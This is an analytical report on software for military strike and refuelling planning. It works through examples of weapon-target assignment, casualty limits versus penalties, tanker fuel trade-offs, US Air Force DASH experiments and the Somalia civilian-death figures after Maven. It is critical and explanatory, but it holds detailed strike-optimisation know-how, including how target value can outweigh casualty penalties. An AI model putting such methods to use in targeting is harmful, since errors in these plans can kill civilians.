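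Suppose analysts expect weapon 1 to cause one civilian casualty at A and three at B, and weapon 2 to cause none at either. With a limit of two expected casualties per attack, the engine can't assign weapon 1 to B. The best remaining plan assigns both weapons to A, for 9.4 points and one expected casualty.

With a cost, the engine subtracts a number of points for each expected casualty. The plan then depends on that number:

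| Points subtracted per expected casualty | Plan chosen | Expected value destroyed | Expected casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1.6 | 1 to B, 2 to A | 12.6 | 3 |
| Between 1.6 and 2.4 | Both to A | 9.4 | 1 |
| More than 2.4 | 2 to A, 1 unused | 7 | 0 |

A casualty penalty favors less harmful plans but, as in the ranking, a high enough target value can outweigh it. At 2 points per casualty, the engine assigns both weapons to A. If the commander doubles B's value to 16, the engine switches to the plan with three expected casualties. Under the limit, weapon 1 can't be assigned to B, however valuable B becomes.

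A limit has the opposite weakness, because it treats all plans below it as equally acceptable. If two plans destroy the same value, but one is expected to cause two casualties and the other none, the engine scores them equally. A limit on each attack also doesn't restrict the total, so 300 attacks with 1.9 expected casualties each would all be allowed, even though they add up to 570. A limit also doesn't replace the legal judgement of proportionality.

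An engine can use both, with a limit to exclude the most harmful attacks and a penalty to choose among the rest. It should apply the limit before it matches weapons to targets. Voke would apply rules on proportionality and collateral damage to the model's output, which works for a single target but can weaken a plan for several. If the engine first produces the plan worth 12.6 points and a rule then removes the attack on B, weapon 1 is left unused and the plan destroys 7 points. If the limit applies from the start, the engine finds the plan worth 9.4 points.

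Both methods also depend on the target record being correct. If the record lists a school as a barracks, the attack may stay within the limit and add almost nothing to the cost.

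## Adding bases, tankers and timing

The best plan in the last example sends one weapon to A and the other to B, but nobody could fly it yet because it leaves out each aircraft's base, refueling point and escorts. Those choices depend on one another, and any of them can rule out a pairing that looked best when the engine was only matching weapons to targets.

The distance from base to target largely determines how much fuel an aircraft needs. If the aircraft can't carry enough at take-off, planners have to assign a tanker, choose a nearer base or find external fuel tanks for it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco of CSET list the supply of external tanks among the questions planners have to answer at the last minute.

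Tankers burn fuel in flight, so the distance from their base affects how much they can give other aircraft. Suppose a tanker takes off with 100 units of fuel, burns 10 an hour and spends three hours on its track, the stretch of sky where other aircraft meet it to refuel. If its base is an hour away, the whole flight takes five hours and leaves 50 units for others. If its base is 15 minutes away, the flight takes three and a half hours and leaves 65. Planners would also hold back a reserve.

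A tanker can serve only a few aircraft at once, so each aircraft needs a time slot. Escorts and jamming aircraft have to reach the defended area together with the strike aircraft, and they may need fuel from the same tanker. If the commander wants to know whether the attack worked, a surveillance aircraft has to pass over the target afterwards. If one of these aircraft is late, the others may burn fuel waiting for it.

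US staffs plan some of these flights separately. Gustafson (2021), in *Flexible Employment of Multirole Assets*, describes one team that matches sorties to the target list while another division assigns surveillance aircraft from its own list, with little coordination. A division with spare aircraft will probably use them on its own lower-priority targets rather than offer them to the other. Gustafson recommends merging the two processes. An engine that planned only strikes would preserve the split. It might send a Reaper drone home after an attack when the drone could have photographed another target nearby.

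### The model in simple notation

Software can treat each complete course of action as one item: a target with its aircraft, base, weapons, escorts, tanker slot and time. For item k, xₖ is 1 if the force flies it and 0 if it doesn't. The item's expected value, vₖ, comes from the assignment formula. The engine chooses the items that make Σₖ vₖxₖ as large as possible without using more of any resource than the force has.

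For tanker fuel, the limit is Σₖ fₖxₖ ≤ F, where fₖ is the fuel that item k takes from a tanker and F is the amount that tanker can give away. The other limits have the same form:

| Resource | What the engine adds up | What the total may not exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Refuelling slots | Items that use one slot on one tanker | 1 |
| Sorties | Flights from one base | The number that base can launch |
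| Weapons | Weapons of one type from one base | That base's stock |
| Escorts and jammers | Aircraft needed in one hour | The number available in that hour |
| Targets | Items that attack the same target | 1 |

The engine handles time windows by listing the same attack at different times as separate items, such as an attack on A at 10:00 and another at 10:30. It leaves out any item whose aircraft can't meet their tanker and escorts in time.

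With 300 targets, five possible bases, four weapon loads, ten tanker slots and twelve take-off times, the list grows to 720,000 items. A solver can build the list gradually, as Bertsimas and Paskov's solver does with combinations of weapons.

### Three targets and one tanker

Here is a new day with new fuel figures for the three invented targets. The fuel covers the strike aircraft and any escorts.

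| Target | Expected value | Tanker fuel needed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7.0 (value 10 × chance 0.7) | 40 units |
| B | 5.6 (value 8 × chance 0.7) | 25 units |
| C | 4.0 (value 5 × chance 0.8) | 25 units |

The tanker flies from the farther base, so it has only 50 units of fuel to give. A strict-priority plan attacks A first, which leaves 10 units, too few for B or C, and gives the day an expected value of 7.0. A plan that maximises expected value attacks B and C for 9.6 but drops the commander's first target. Whether software may make that choice is a question of delegation, but the engine should at least show both plans and explain that the tanker doesn't have enough fuel for both.

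Staff who plan in steps can miss the second plan. If they choose targets before they look at fuel, they would pick A and B, for 12.6, and then find that the pair needs 65 units. If they then cancel B, they are left with A alone. Rossillon's 2015 MIT thesis, *Optimized air asset scheduling within a Joint Aerospace Operations Center (JAOC)*, argues that the air tasking cycle loses some of its overall view because it ranks missions in one step and allocates aircraft and munitions in another. His models do both at once and account for refuelling and for missions that need a package of several aircraft types. He offers quick approximate methods, an exact one and a hybrid, because better schedules can take longer to compute.

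The best plan changes in jumps as the tanker's fuel increases:

| Fuel available | Best plan | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 25 to 39 units | B | 5.6 |
| 40 to 49 | A | 7.0 |
| 50 to 64 | B and C | 9.6 |
| 65 to 89 | A and B | 12.6 |
| 90 or more | A, B and C | 16.6 |

Going from 50 units of fuel to 65 therefore adds 3.0 points to the plan, which is the marginal value of the extra fuel. A planner can use this figure to decide whether the fuel is worth getting. For example, taking 15 units from another mission is worthwhile only if that mission loses less than 3.0 points. Moving the tanker to the nearer base would also add 3.0 points, as would finding a base for A's aircraft that cuts their fuel need from 40 units to 25.

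Under strict priority, the same 15 units of fuel add 5.6 points, because they add B to a plan that had only A. With 65 units, both rules result in A and B, so the commander's priority order no longer conflicts with the highest total.

Solvers often report a marginal value per unit, which can mislead because it comes from a simplified problem in which the force can carry out a fraction of an attack. In this example, each unit between 50 and 65 is worth 0.175 points in the simplified problem. In reality, the first 14 extra units add nothing, and the fifteenth adds 3.0 points. A planner who wants to know what a second tanker would add should have the engine solve the problem again with it included.

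A plan can have enough fuel and still fail because of timing. Suppose the tanker has 65 units of fuel, but A's and B's aircraft both need its 10:00 slot to meet their escorts. If C's aircraft can use the 10:30 slot, the best plan is A and C, worth 11.0. That is 1.6 points less than the best plan without the clash, and more fuel wouldn't make up the difference.

People also negotiate how much fuel aircraft will take. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Air Force Launches a 10-Ship Tanker Sortie in 24 Hours* describes an exercise in July 2025 in which ten tankers gave 470,000 pounds of fuel to six transport aircraft over the Pacific. Lieutenant Colonel Kelsey Payton, who oversaw the refuelling, said that when the transports want more tankers than she has, she asks whether they can take less fuel, perhaps 10,000 pounds less each. An engine that treats A's 40 units as fixed will drop A when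 the tanker has 39. A better engine would show that the plan is one unit short, so that somebody can ask the squadron whether it can take less.

### What Jigsaw has saved

Planners at the US air operations centre at Al Udeid in Qatar used to work out refuelling on whiteboards. In 2017 the Air Force and the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, launched an application called Jigsaw to replace the whiteboards. Federal News Network reports that the centre came to use Jigsaw for all its refuelling missions.

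General Jeffrey Harrigian, then the US air commander in the Middle East, gave an early figure of 350,000 pounds of fuel saved a week, or about 52,000 gallons, according to Breaking Defense. The U.S. Air Force's *The Air Force seeks to accelerate efficiency* later gave higher figures. It reports that Jigsaw improved the use of tankers by 3.6 per cent, which saved 1.8 tanker sorties a day, 180,000 gallons a week and nine aircrews. If 1.8 sorties are 3.6 per cent of the total, planners were scheduling about 50 a day.

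Moving the work off the whiteboard probably produced most of this saving. The Air Force was still developing Jigsaw's automatic planning feature when it published these figures. It estimated that the feature would cut planning time to less than 30 minutes and raise efficiency by another 10 per cent, equivalent to flying an average day's order with five fewer tankers. An Air Force official told Federal News Network that savings could grow as much as fivefold. The 10 per cent estimate implies a little less than fourfold, from 3.6 to 13.6 per cent.

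Kessel Run, which developed Jigsaw, has also delivered it to two NATO units and says it has saved more than $500 million in fuel costs. That total is hard to reconcile with the weekly figures. At the 200,000 gallons a week that Federal News Network reports, ten years of use would save 104 million gallons, so each gallon would have to cost almost $5. The weekly savings may have grown well beyond the published rate, or the total may include the cost of transporting fuel to where aircraft need it.

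Jigsaw solves a smaller problem than the one in the example. As these accounts describe it, Jigsaw finds an efficient way to refuel missions that planners have already chosen. It could show that one tanker is enough for B and C, but it doesn't choose between that pair and A.

### Scheduling tankers and receivers together

Traditional tools first schedule the receivers (the aircraft that take on fuel) and then find tankers to meet them. The first step fixes each receiver's refueling time, so even when a receiver could wait ten minutes for a nearby tanker, a less suitable one has to fly farther to reach it.

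MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Aerial Refueling Optimization Engine* schedules both groups at once. In test scenarios, its schedules used up to 12.6 per cent less fuel than the step-by-step approach, with the largest savings where there were many possible routes and times. The laboratory describes the savings for the military as potential, since they depend on putting the engine into operation.

Other researchers have chosen different goals. Marrone, in a student project at MIT, looks for the fewest tankers and the least fuel needed to meet every request. *The Dynamic Bowser Routing Problem* (2017) gives one version that minimises total lateness, giving some aircraft more weight than others, and another that pursues several objectives in order of importance. Panos (2007), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming And Aerial Refueling*, estimates how each decision will affect later ones. This matters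 because a tanker that refuels B at 10:00 has less fuel left for C at 11:00.

These goals can conflict. A schedule that saves fuel by delaying A's aircraft may make them miss their escorts. A rule that every request must be met also doesn't cover the hardest case, when there isn't enough fuel to meet them all. With 50 units of fuel, no schedule can serve A, B and C, so the software needs a rule for choosing which to drop, and research on saving fuel doesn't supply one.

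### AI for airlift

Much of the recent work on AI planning concerns air mobility, which means moving cargo, troops and fuel. ARTIV, an airlift planner from the company DEFCON AI, has a slider that sets how much disruption a plan should withstand. A more resilient plan needs more aircraft and crews, but DEFCON AI's Selva told Breaking Defense (2024) that the software brings real savings in both "unless you turn the resiliency knob really high". The company was trying to add trucks, trains and cargo ships while keeping computing time below ten minutes. ARTIV serves the planning staff of Air Mobility Command, not the operations centre that directs individual aircraft.

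That centre, the 618th, directs about a thousand aircraft and has sponsored language tools of its own. MIT News' *Artificial intelligence enhances air mobility planning*, from April 2025, describes software that summarises hundreds of daily chat messages and might flag problems such as a crew lacking visas. Another tool, still in development at the time, would predict how long unloading takes. Neither tool chooses a route, but a scheduler could use a good unloading prediction in place of a standard allowance. Estimating more accurately when an aircraft will be free is as useful for scheduling as a faster algorithm.

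*Intelligent C-17 Load Planning* reports larger gains from deciding which cargo goes on which transport aircraft. Its method needed 23 per cent fewer flights and filled the aircraft 15 per cent better. Cargo is the part of air planning most like commercial delivery, so these results show what optimisation can do when flights do not have to be timed to meet escorts or tankers.

### The comparison with parcel delivery

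Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco compare strike planning to the work of FedEx, UPS and Amazon, with weapons as the parcels, bases as the warehouses, aircraft as the vans and targets as the addresses. Much of the comparison holds, because parcel companies also have limited vehicles, stock in particular places and promised delivery times. They rework their schedules as urgent parcels arrive, much as planners must when a commander moves a target up the list. Air Force officers have drawn on the same companies for airlift. Air University's *Optimization of Cargo Processing, Load Planning Tools, and Supply Chain Velocity* summarises a 2024 thesis that used the companies' practices to look for ways to reduce empty flights. The companies keep their algorithms secret, so CSET relied on conversations with people in the industry, academic research, trade articles and published company documents. It can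 therefore show that such software works on a huge scale, but not exactly how.

The comparison is weaker on coordination. Most delivery vans can finish their rounds if another breaks down, but a strike package may have to turn back if its jamming aircraft doesn't arrive. Parcel companies can also hire extra vans before a holiday, while an air force can't rent military tankers at short notice.

CSET acknowledges that UPS doesn't deliver in contested environments, but says the Army is already funding work on routing through them. That work may help with trucks, but in the air an enemy can watch where tankers fly and attack the track or the base. In the example, the nearer base gives the higher value every day, so a solver that doesn't account for the enemy will choose it every day, and the enemy will learn to expect the tanker there. Alternating between the two bases would lower the average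 value from 12.6 points to 11.1 but make the tanker harder to find.

Hoch and Yoon (2026), in another MIT student project, added the risk of attack on the ground to a tanker schedule. In one benchmark, the number of tankers with a ground-risk score above 0.9 fell from 68 to 46, with roughly no net penalty. Accounting for the threat before scheduling reduced the risk much more than moving tankers afterwards, but with trade-offs in air risk and missions completed. Hoch and Yoon describe their estimates as order-of-magnitude only.

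Losses also matter more when attacks share a tanker. If one tanker carries all 50 units for B and C and has to turn back, both attacks fail. With two tankers carrying 25 units each, a single failure stops only one attack. If every tanker has the same chance of failing, the two plans have the same expected value, so an engine that ranks plans only by expected value will rate them equally. If flying a second tanker adds any cost, the engine will choose the single-tanker plan.

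The largest difference is in the consequences of a mistake. Parcel companies can tolerate a small error rate because they can correct most errors afterwards. Customers usually complain about a wrong delivery, and the driver can collect the parcel. Nobody can take back a bomb dropped on the wrong address, and it may have killed the people there. The commercial record is therefore good evidence that software can produce a workable schedule for a large fleet in minutes, but it is no evidence that the schedule is safe to act on without checking.

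### Replanning after a change

When one input changes, an engine can solve the whole problem again. CSET expects this to help planners with late targets, because the software could trace the effects through the plan and present options. The idea has a long history. The Air University review *Application of AI for Global Transportation Planning* credits an earlier tool called DART with cutting the time to produce deployment plans from four days to hours.

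A tiny change in the inputs can produce a completely different best plan. With 50 units of fuel, the best plan is to attack B and C, but with 49 it is to attack only A. The switch cancels two missions and adds a third, which means new briefings, new orders and different weapons for the ground crews to load. The solver doesn't limit these changes because its formula includes no penalty for them.

Designers can add one by subtracting a penalty for each attack that the new plan adds or cancels. Suppose the force has already prepared to attack B and C, and the penalty is 1 point:

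| New fuel total | Plan | Expected value | Changes | Value after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 units | A | 7.0 | 3 | 4.0 |
| 49 units | B | 5.6 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 65 units | B and C | 9.6 | 0 | 9.6 |
| 65 units | A and B | 12.6 | 2 | 10.6 |

When the unit is missing, the engine now cancels C and leaves B alone. It still replaces C with A when 15 more units arrive, because that gain outweighs the disruption.

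The penalty for changing a mission should rise as take-off approaches. A change two days ahead takes some typing, but a change after the crews have loaded their weapons can take hours. At some point the engine should treat a mission as fixed unless a person releases it. Too high a penalty, however, keeps an outdated plan in place after the commander's priorities have changed. No penalty should apply when staff cancel an attack because they have learned that the target is a clinic or a school. That cancellation has to be a firm rule, or it could be outweighed in the formula by the inconvenience of changing the plan.

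Spare capacity also reduces the need to replan. The plan for B and C uses all 50 units, while the plan for A leaves 10 spare. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the tanker turns out to be 5 units short after take-off, forcing C's aircraft to turn back. The expected value of the B and C plan drops from 9.6 to 8.8, still above 7.0 for A. A alone would have the higher expected value only if the chance of a shortage exceeded 65 per cent. The B and C plan is worth the risk here, but planners can see that only if the engine reports each plan's spare capacity as well as its total value.

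Real changes are often much bigger than one unit of fuel. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that only about half the tankers meant for the 2025 Pacific exercise arrived, because the others had to support real operations as the US prepared to strike Iranian nuclear sites.

Crews also have to receive the new plan. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2025) reports that transport and tanker crews have long struggled with mid-flight changes because they relied on radios that work only within visual range. At a large Air Force exercise in the Pacific in summer 2025, AI software and in-flight Wi-Fi helped C-130 transport crews keep up. Two aircraft in the ten-tanker refuelling mission had similar connections, which let their formations adjust the rendezvous on the way. But an exercise has no enemy jamming the signal, so a strike planner can't assume every aircraft will get the update.

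### Planning against 90 days of munitions

The tasking cycle plans one day at a time, but a missile fired today is not replaced for weeks or months. Defense One reported that after the Iran war, Stanley called for a 90-day picture of munitions, which requires planning further ahead. At that campaign's average of about 340 targets a day, the picture would have to cover weapons for roughly 31,000 targets.

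An engine that plans only one day ahead gives leftover weapons no value, so it will use a scarce missile for even a small gain. To plan further ahead, it has to track the stock from day to day. Each day's stock equals the previous day's, minus what the force uses, plus what arrives, and it can't fall below zero on any of the 90 days. The engine needs a separate count for each type of weapon at each base, because a missile in the wrong country is no use for the next day's mission.

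Suppose the force has one scarce missile left and expects no delivery for 90 days. Using it on C today would destroy an expected 4.0 points, compared with 3.0 for an ordinary bomb, so the missile adds 1.0. If the enemy repairs A next month, using the missile there would add 5.0 points over a bomb. The force should therefore save the missile only if the chance of needing to attack A again is above 20 per cent.

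The calculation is easy, but the 20 per cent is hard to estimate because it depends on forecasts of how long the war will last, what the enemy will repair and when the factories will deliver. The engine uses those forecasts to set the value of each weapon, so errors in them affect every day's plan. A theatre headquarters may also set that value too low if it counts only its own needs, since another theatre could need the same missiles more. Somebody above both headquarters therefore has to set the value or divide the stock between them.

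Munitions planning also depends on tankers. The War Zone's *Veteran KC-135 Base Commander’s View Of Epic Fury’s Strain* describes tankers refuelling transport aircraft loaded with Patriot air-defence missiles during the build-up and the war, as part of thousands of tanker sorties. A tanker that is helping to bring weapons into the theatre can't refuel strike aircraft at the same time, so an engine has to plan the 90-day stock and the daily strikes together.

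## How good the recommendations are

There is little public evidence of how good these recommendations are, only one official's remark about exercises in 2023 and a series of US Air Force experiments that began in 2025. The software did worse than people in the 2023 exercises, but the best tool in one of the 2025 experiments did much better than people. None of these tests covered a full day of air attacks or showed how the plans would have worked in a war.

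### Central Command's exercises in 2023

In late 2023 US Central Command tested an AI recommendation engine in exercises. Schuyler Moore, the command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg News that its proposals "frequently fell short" of people's at putting attacks in order and choosing weapons (*US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*).

Moore gave no figures, so nobody outside the command can tell how often the engine fell short or by how much. Her remark is still some evidence, because she had no obvious reason to understate how well the software worked. In the same interview she said Maven's image recognition had helped to narrow down targets for more than 85 US air strikes on 2 February 2024. Central Command had moved image recognition from exercises into combat within about a year, but its recommendation engine was still doing worse than the command's staff.

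She also said that when the AI makes a mistake, "it tends to be pretty obvious when something is off". That is more plausible for image recognition than for planning. Anyone looking at the picture can see when the software has put a box around a rock. In the earlier two-weapon example, sending both weapons to target A looks sensible, and a planner would have to work out the alternatives to find that it destroys a quarter less than the best plan.

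The software has changed a great deal since 2023, so Moore's verdict doesn't describe Maven's current asset recommender. No official has since said publicly how that recommender compares with a human staff.

### DASH-2: more options than anyone can read

The Air Force calls its experiments Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Each lasts about two weeks and brings software developers together with the military crews who would use their tools. After the first sprint, in April 2025, the officer in charge said machine support could "dramatically reduce decision time and improve decision quality" (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*).

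In the summer of 2025, DASH-2 tested tools for choosing the best available weapon system for an already identified target. Six company teams and one military team watched crews make this choice without help, then built tools for it. At the end, crews with the tools competed against crews without them.

Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team that ran the experiment, gave the results in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The software generated 10 courses of action in roughly 8 seconds, while the operators generated three in 16 minutes, but not all of the software's options were workable. In one example Claude gave, the software proposed a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud. In terms of the assignment formula, it was using a chance of success for clear skies. Claude partly blamed the two-week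 schedule, which left too little time to build in checks.

The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* is more favourable, describing the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. The higher figure is a projection, because the developers had not made the change when the crews used the tool.

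Claude and the official account can both be right, because human crews propose unworkable plans too. But if the software is as accurate as the crews and produces many more plans, it will also produce many more bad ones. If 70 per cent of each side's options are valid, a crew that offers three will include about one bad option, and software that offers 10 will include about three. Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At 70 per cent validity, about 90 of those 300 would be bad.

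Nobody can read 300 options for one target, so the quality of the first few matters most. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that the tools ranked their solutions by the situation and the commander's intent. Neither Claude nor the official account gave the share of top-ranked options that were valid.

The speed claims for DASH-2 vary widely:

- Claude's figures, 8 seconds against 16 minutes, make the software 120 times faster.
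- Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, called it 16 times faster, as Collins reports.
- Some press accounts have used a figure of 400 times.

The 400-fold figure probably compares options produced per second. Ten options in 8 seconds is 1.25 a second, and three options in 16 minutes is one every 320 seconds, so the ratio is exactly 400. This measures how fast the software produces options and doesn't mean that a commander gets an answer 400 times sooner. Ohlund's lower figure may include time that people spent working with the software, but he doesn't explain it in his published remark.

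The 8 seconds cover only the machine's part of the work. An operator still has to read the options and notice the one that needs a clear sky. The time from receiving the problem to approving a workable plan would be a more useful figure, but the Air Force hasn't published it.

### DASH-3: 97 per cent against 48 per cent

In the third experiment, in September 2025, crews from the United States, Canada and Britain planned air strikes, moved aircraft away from a damaged base, investigated an unusual electronic signal and protected a drifting Navy vessel. The tools had to consider fuel, timing, routes and supporting aircraft, so the task was closer to planning a complete strike package than the weapon choice in DASH-2 was.

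*Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own article, by Henley, reports that software produced courses of action in under a minute, and that 97 per cent of the best tool's were "viable and tactically valid". People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options met that standard.

The Air Force judged the plans, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. Ohlund's team led the experiment and is also developing the command system that the tools are supposed to connect to, so it had an interest in a good result. The two accounts don't define "viable" or give the judges' names, whether the judges knew which plans came from software, or how many plans each side produced. The Air Force doesn't appear to have released the data.

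The comparison also sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. Picking the best tool after the test overstates how good it is, because the top score is usually partly luck. Suppose six equally good tools each produce 20 plans, and each plan has an 80 per cent chance of being viable. The best of the six will score about 91 per cent on average. Luck can't explain the whole gap in DASH-3, though. If all six tools were at the human level of 48 per cent, the best would score only a little over 60 per cent on average. The best tool was almost certainly better than the crews at these problems under these conditions.

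Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the conditions were hard on the crews, partly by design. The organisers gave the crews problems outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews also had to use unclassified approximations of the systems and data they knew.

The crews and the software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, with the commander's intent, statistics on missiles and jammers, and the chance that each would defeat a given target. The crews often forgot or misremembered this material, while the best tools retained all of it. But the developers of the winning tool had reworked every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form their software could use. The software's time of under a minute doesn't include that preparation, which someone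 on a real staff would have to repeat whenever the data or the guidance changed.

DASH-3 therefore mainly tests the ability to apply a new, accurate briefing quickly. Software should be good at that, and the ability is useful to a staff in an unfamiliar crisis. The test provides less evidence about how an experienced crew performs on a familiar problem, or how software performs using day-old squadron spreadsheets.

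It also couldn't show whether developers had fixed the best-known fault from DASH-2, choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. The simulation didn't fully include weather, so organisers announced its effects by hand, as airfield closures or delays. An infrared weapon chosen for a cloudy target might have passed as viable. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output from an AI model, but a poor choice of sensor is an ordinary planning mistake rather than a hallucination.

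The 97 and 48 per cent figures are averages over all the options, but a commander needs only one good plan. If a crew offers three options, as in DASH-2, and each has an independent 48 per cent chance of being viable, the chance that at least one is viable is about 86 per cent. The real chance is probably lower, because a crew that has misunderstood a jammer is likely to make the same mistake in all three plans. The crew must also recognise which option is viable.

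A viable plan may still need a lot of work. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the output "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that can be carried out in the framework the Air Force uses. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for planning staffs to use in operations.

### The experiments of 2026

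In May 2026 the Air Force ran a larger experiment, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH). It combined tools from the first three DASH events, according to the official release in EIN Presswire's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*. Combining tools is a harder test than running each one alone, because one tool's mistakes become the next one's inputs. If three tools run in sequence are each right 90 per cent of the time and nothing catches their errors, the final result is right about 73 per cent of the time.

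Ohlund told DefenseScoop afterwards that the data analysis was "ongoing" but that the first trends showed a significant gain in speed. The Air Force announced the results of a later DASH round in September. Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reports that a Space Force officer led a mixed crew in that round and that researchers collected data on the operators' workload. The laboratory running the round had also built government-owned software that lets competing companies' tools work in one test environment.

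That software could make a fair comparison much easier, because every tool could receive the same data and problems. But no viability figures from either 2026 event appear to be public, so the 97 per cent from DASH-3 remains the strongest published result, and nobody has publicly repeated it.

### Whether 20 people can match 2,000

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, an early user of Maven, has claimed that 20 people using the software can match a targeting cell of 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Probasco of CSET reported this often-repeated claim in a 2024 study of the corps' work with Maven.

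The claim is about how many staff are needed for a similar amount of work, not how often each staff chose the wrong target or a poor weapon. If 20 people handle as many targets as 2,000 did, each target gets a hundredth as much human attention as before. That is a real saving if the rest was spent retyping coordinates and searching for files. But if some of it was spent questioning doubtful records, the smaller staff may let more errors through.

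More than 20 years separate the two staffs, a period that brought better networks, digital maps and imagery as well as Maven. A small cell may also rely on people elsewhere, such as those who maintain the software or update target records, and a count of the people in the room leaves them out.

Sankar claims that one person can now plan in four hours what took 50 people two weeks. Like the previous claim, this one concerns Maven as a whole, so neither shows how much ranking targets or recommending assets contributes. At most, the two claims suggest that integrated software saves a lot of labour.

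### Civilian deaths in Somalia

Laboratory tests can't show whether software makes strikes more or less harmful. The most detailed public attempt to study this uses records from Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven's image recognition in December 2017. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars, compares the two years before that date with the two years after.

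Airwars records strikes that local sources or others attribute to US forces, and the civilian harm reported from each. The figures below, except those in the last row, are from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a summary of the investigation. The last row is derived from the other figures.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
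| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, lowest estimate | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Lowest estimate of deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than in the earlier period. The higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19 of the 54 additional deaths.

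Chance could explain the change in how often strikes harmed civilians. About nine of the earlier strikes (1 in 7) and about 31 of the later ones (1 in 5) harmed civilians. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, samples of this size would differ by at least that much roughly a quarter of the time.

The rules for strikes also changed in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, when President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Brian Castner told Democracy Now! that under Obama, US forces had needed near certainty that they would not harm civilians. The new directive also let them kill anyone they judged to be a member of the armed group Al Shabab, rather than only people who threatened the United States, and required less coordination between agencies beforehand, according to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*. Looser rules would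 probably increase both the number of strikes and the harm from each.

The "before" period starts in December 2015 and covers about 15 months under the old rules and nine under the new, while the "after" period falls entirely under the new rules. Comparing only the last nine months of the "before" period with the later two years would better separate the effects of the two changes, but the sample would be even smaller.

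The investigation acknowledges that other factors contributed. *Maven's dawn* (2026), the version that Airwars published, notes that the military keeps secret which strikes used Maven, so Shabibi had to compare time periods instead of comparing strikes that used AI with strikes that didn't. The Intercept calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. Palantir replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war but offered no figures, and the article includes no response from the Pentagon.

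The death counts are also disputed. *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (The Intercept, 2020) reports that Airwars estimated in 2020 that US actions in Somalia had killed between 71 and 139 civilians since 2007, while US Africa Command acknowledged two. The lowest estimates for the two periods in the new investigation add up to 104, more than the minimum of 71 that Airwars gave in 2020 for the whole time since 2007. Airwars must have revised or reclassified its records since then. Such revisions are normal as new testimony comes in, but they could change the comparison again.

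### What Somalia can and can't tell about asset allocation

In 2017 Maven only did image recognition. Its first models detected objects correctly less than 30 per cent of the time in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 per cent, according to Manson's book, as cited in Bot Mutiny. These figures may not apply to Somalia, since developers had first trained the models on footage from there.

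Even a correct detection can lead to a disastrous strike. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, a farm worker who survived, said he and two friends were driving home from an olive press. If so, Maven detected the vehicle correctly and the mistake was about who was in it. His friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim.

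Choosing the aircraft and weapon is a separate decision with its own effects on civilians. It determines the size of the explosion, the direction of attack and the hour, none of which a target detector chooses. Even a perfect allocation engine would not have identified who was in the vehicle, so the Somalia figures are almost no evidence of whether an asset recommender picks well.

Total harm depends on the number of strikes as well as the harm from each. If better weapon choices halve civilian deaths per strike but faster planning triples the number of strikes, total civilian deaths rise by half. Supporters and critics could then cite different but accurate figures, because deaths per strike fell while total deaths rose.

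### The case that better tools could reduce harm

A recommendation engine could protect civilians by finding plans that hurried staff would miss, since they might settle for the first one that destroys enough. In the earlier weapon-matching example, a high enough penalty for civilian casualties made the engine choose a plan that destroyed 7 points of target value with no expected casualties. An engine can also compare a smaller weapon, a different approach or a later hour for every target on the list, and repeat the comparison when the plan changes.

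The hour an engine recommends for a strike depends on which outcomes its designers have it score. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports on an investigation of 884 US and US-led coalition air operations, which linked strikes at night and in the early morning to especially high civilian losses. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official responsible for civilian protection, explained that it can be easier to find a target at home at those hours, when children and other relatives may also be there. An engine that scores only the chance of success would tend to recommend those hours, while one that also scores civilian harm could recommend the afternoon if someone gives it a realistic estimate of who is in the house and when.

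An engine could reduce harm in these ways, but no public study shows that one has. Shabibi found no evidence that introducing Maven in Somalia reduced harm or improved accuracy. The weaknesses in his figures that leave open whether Maven caused deaths also leave open whether it prevented some, since the toll might have been higher without it.

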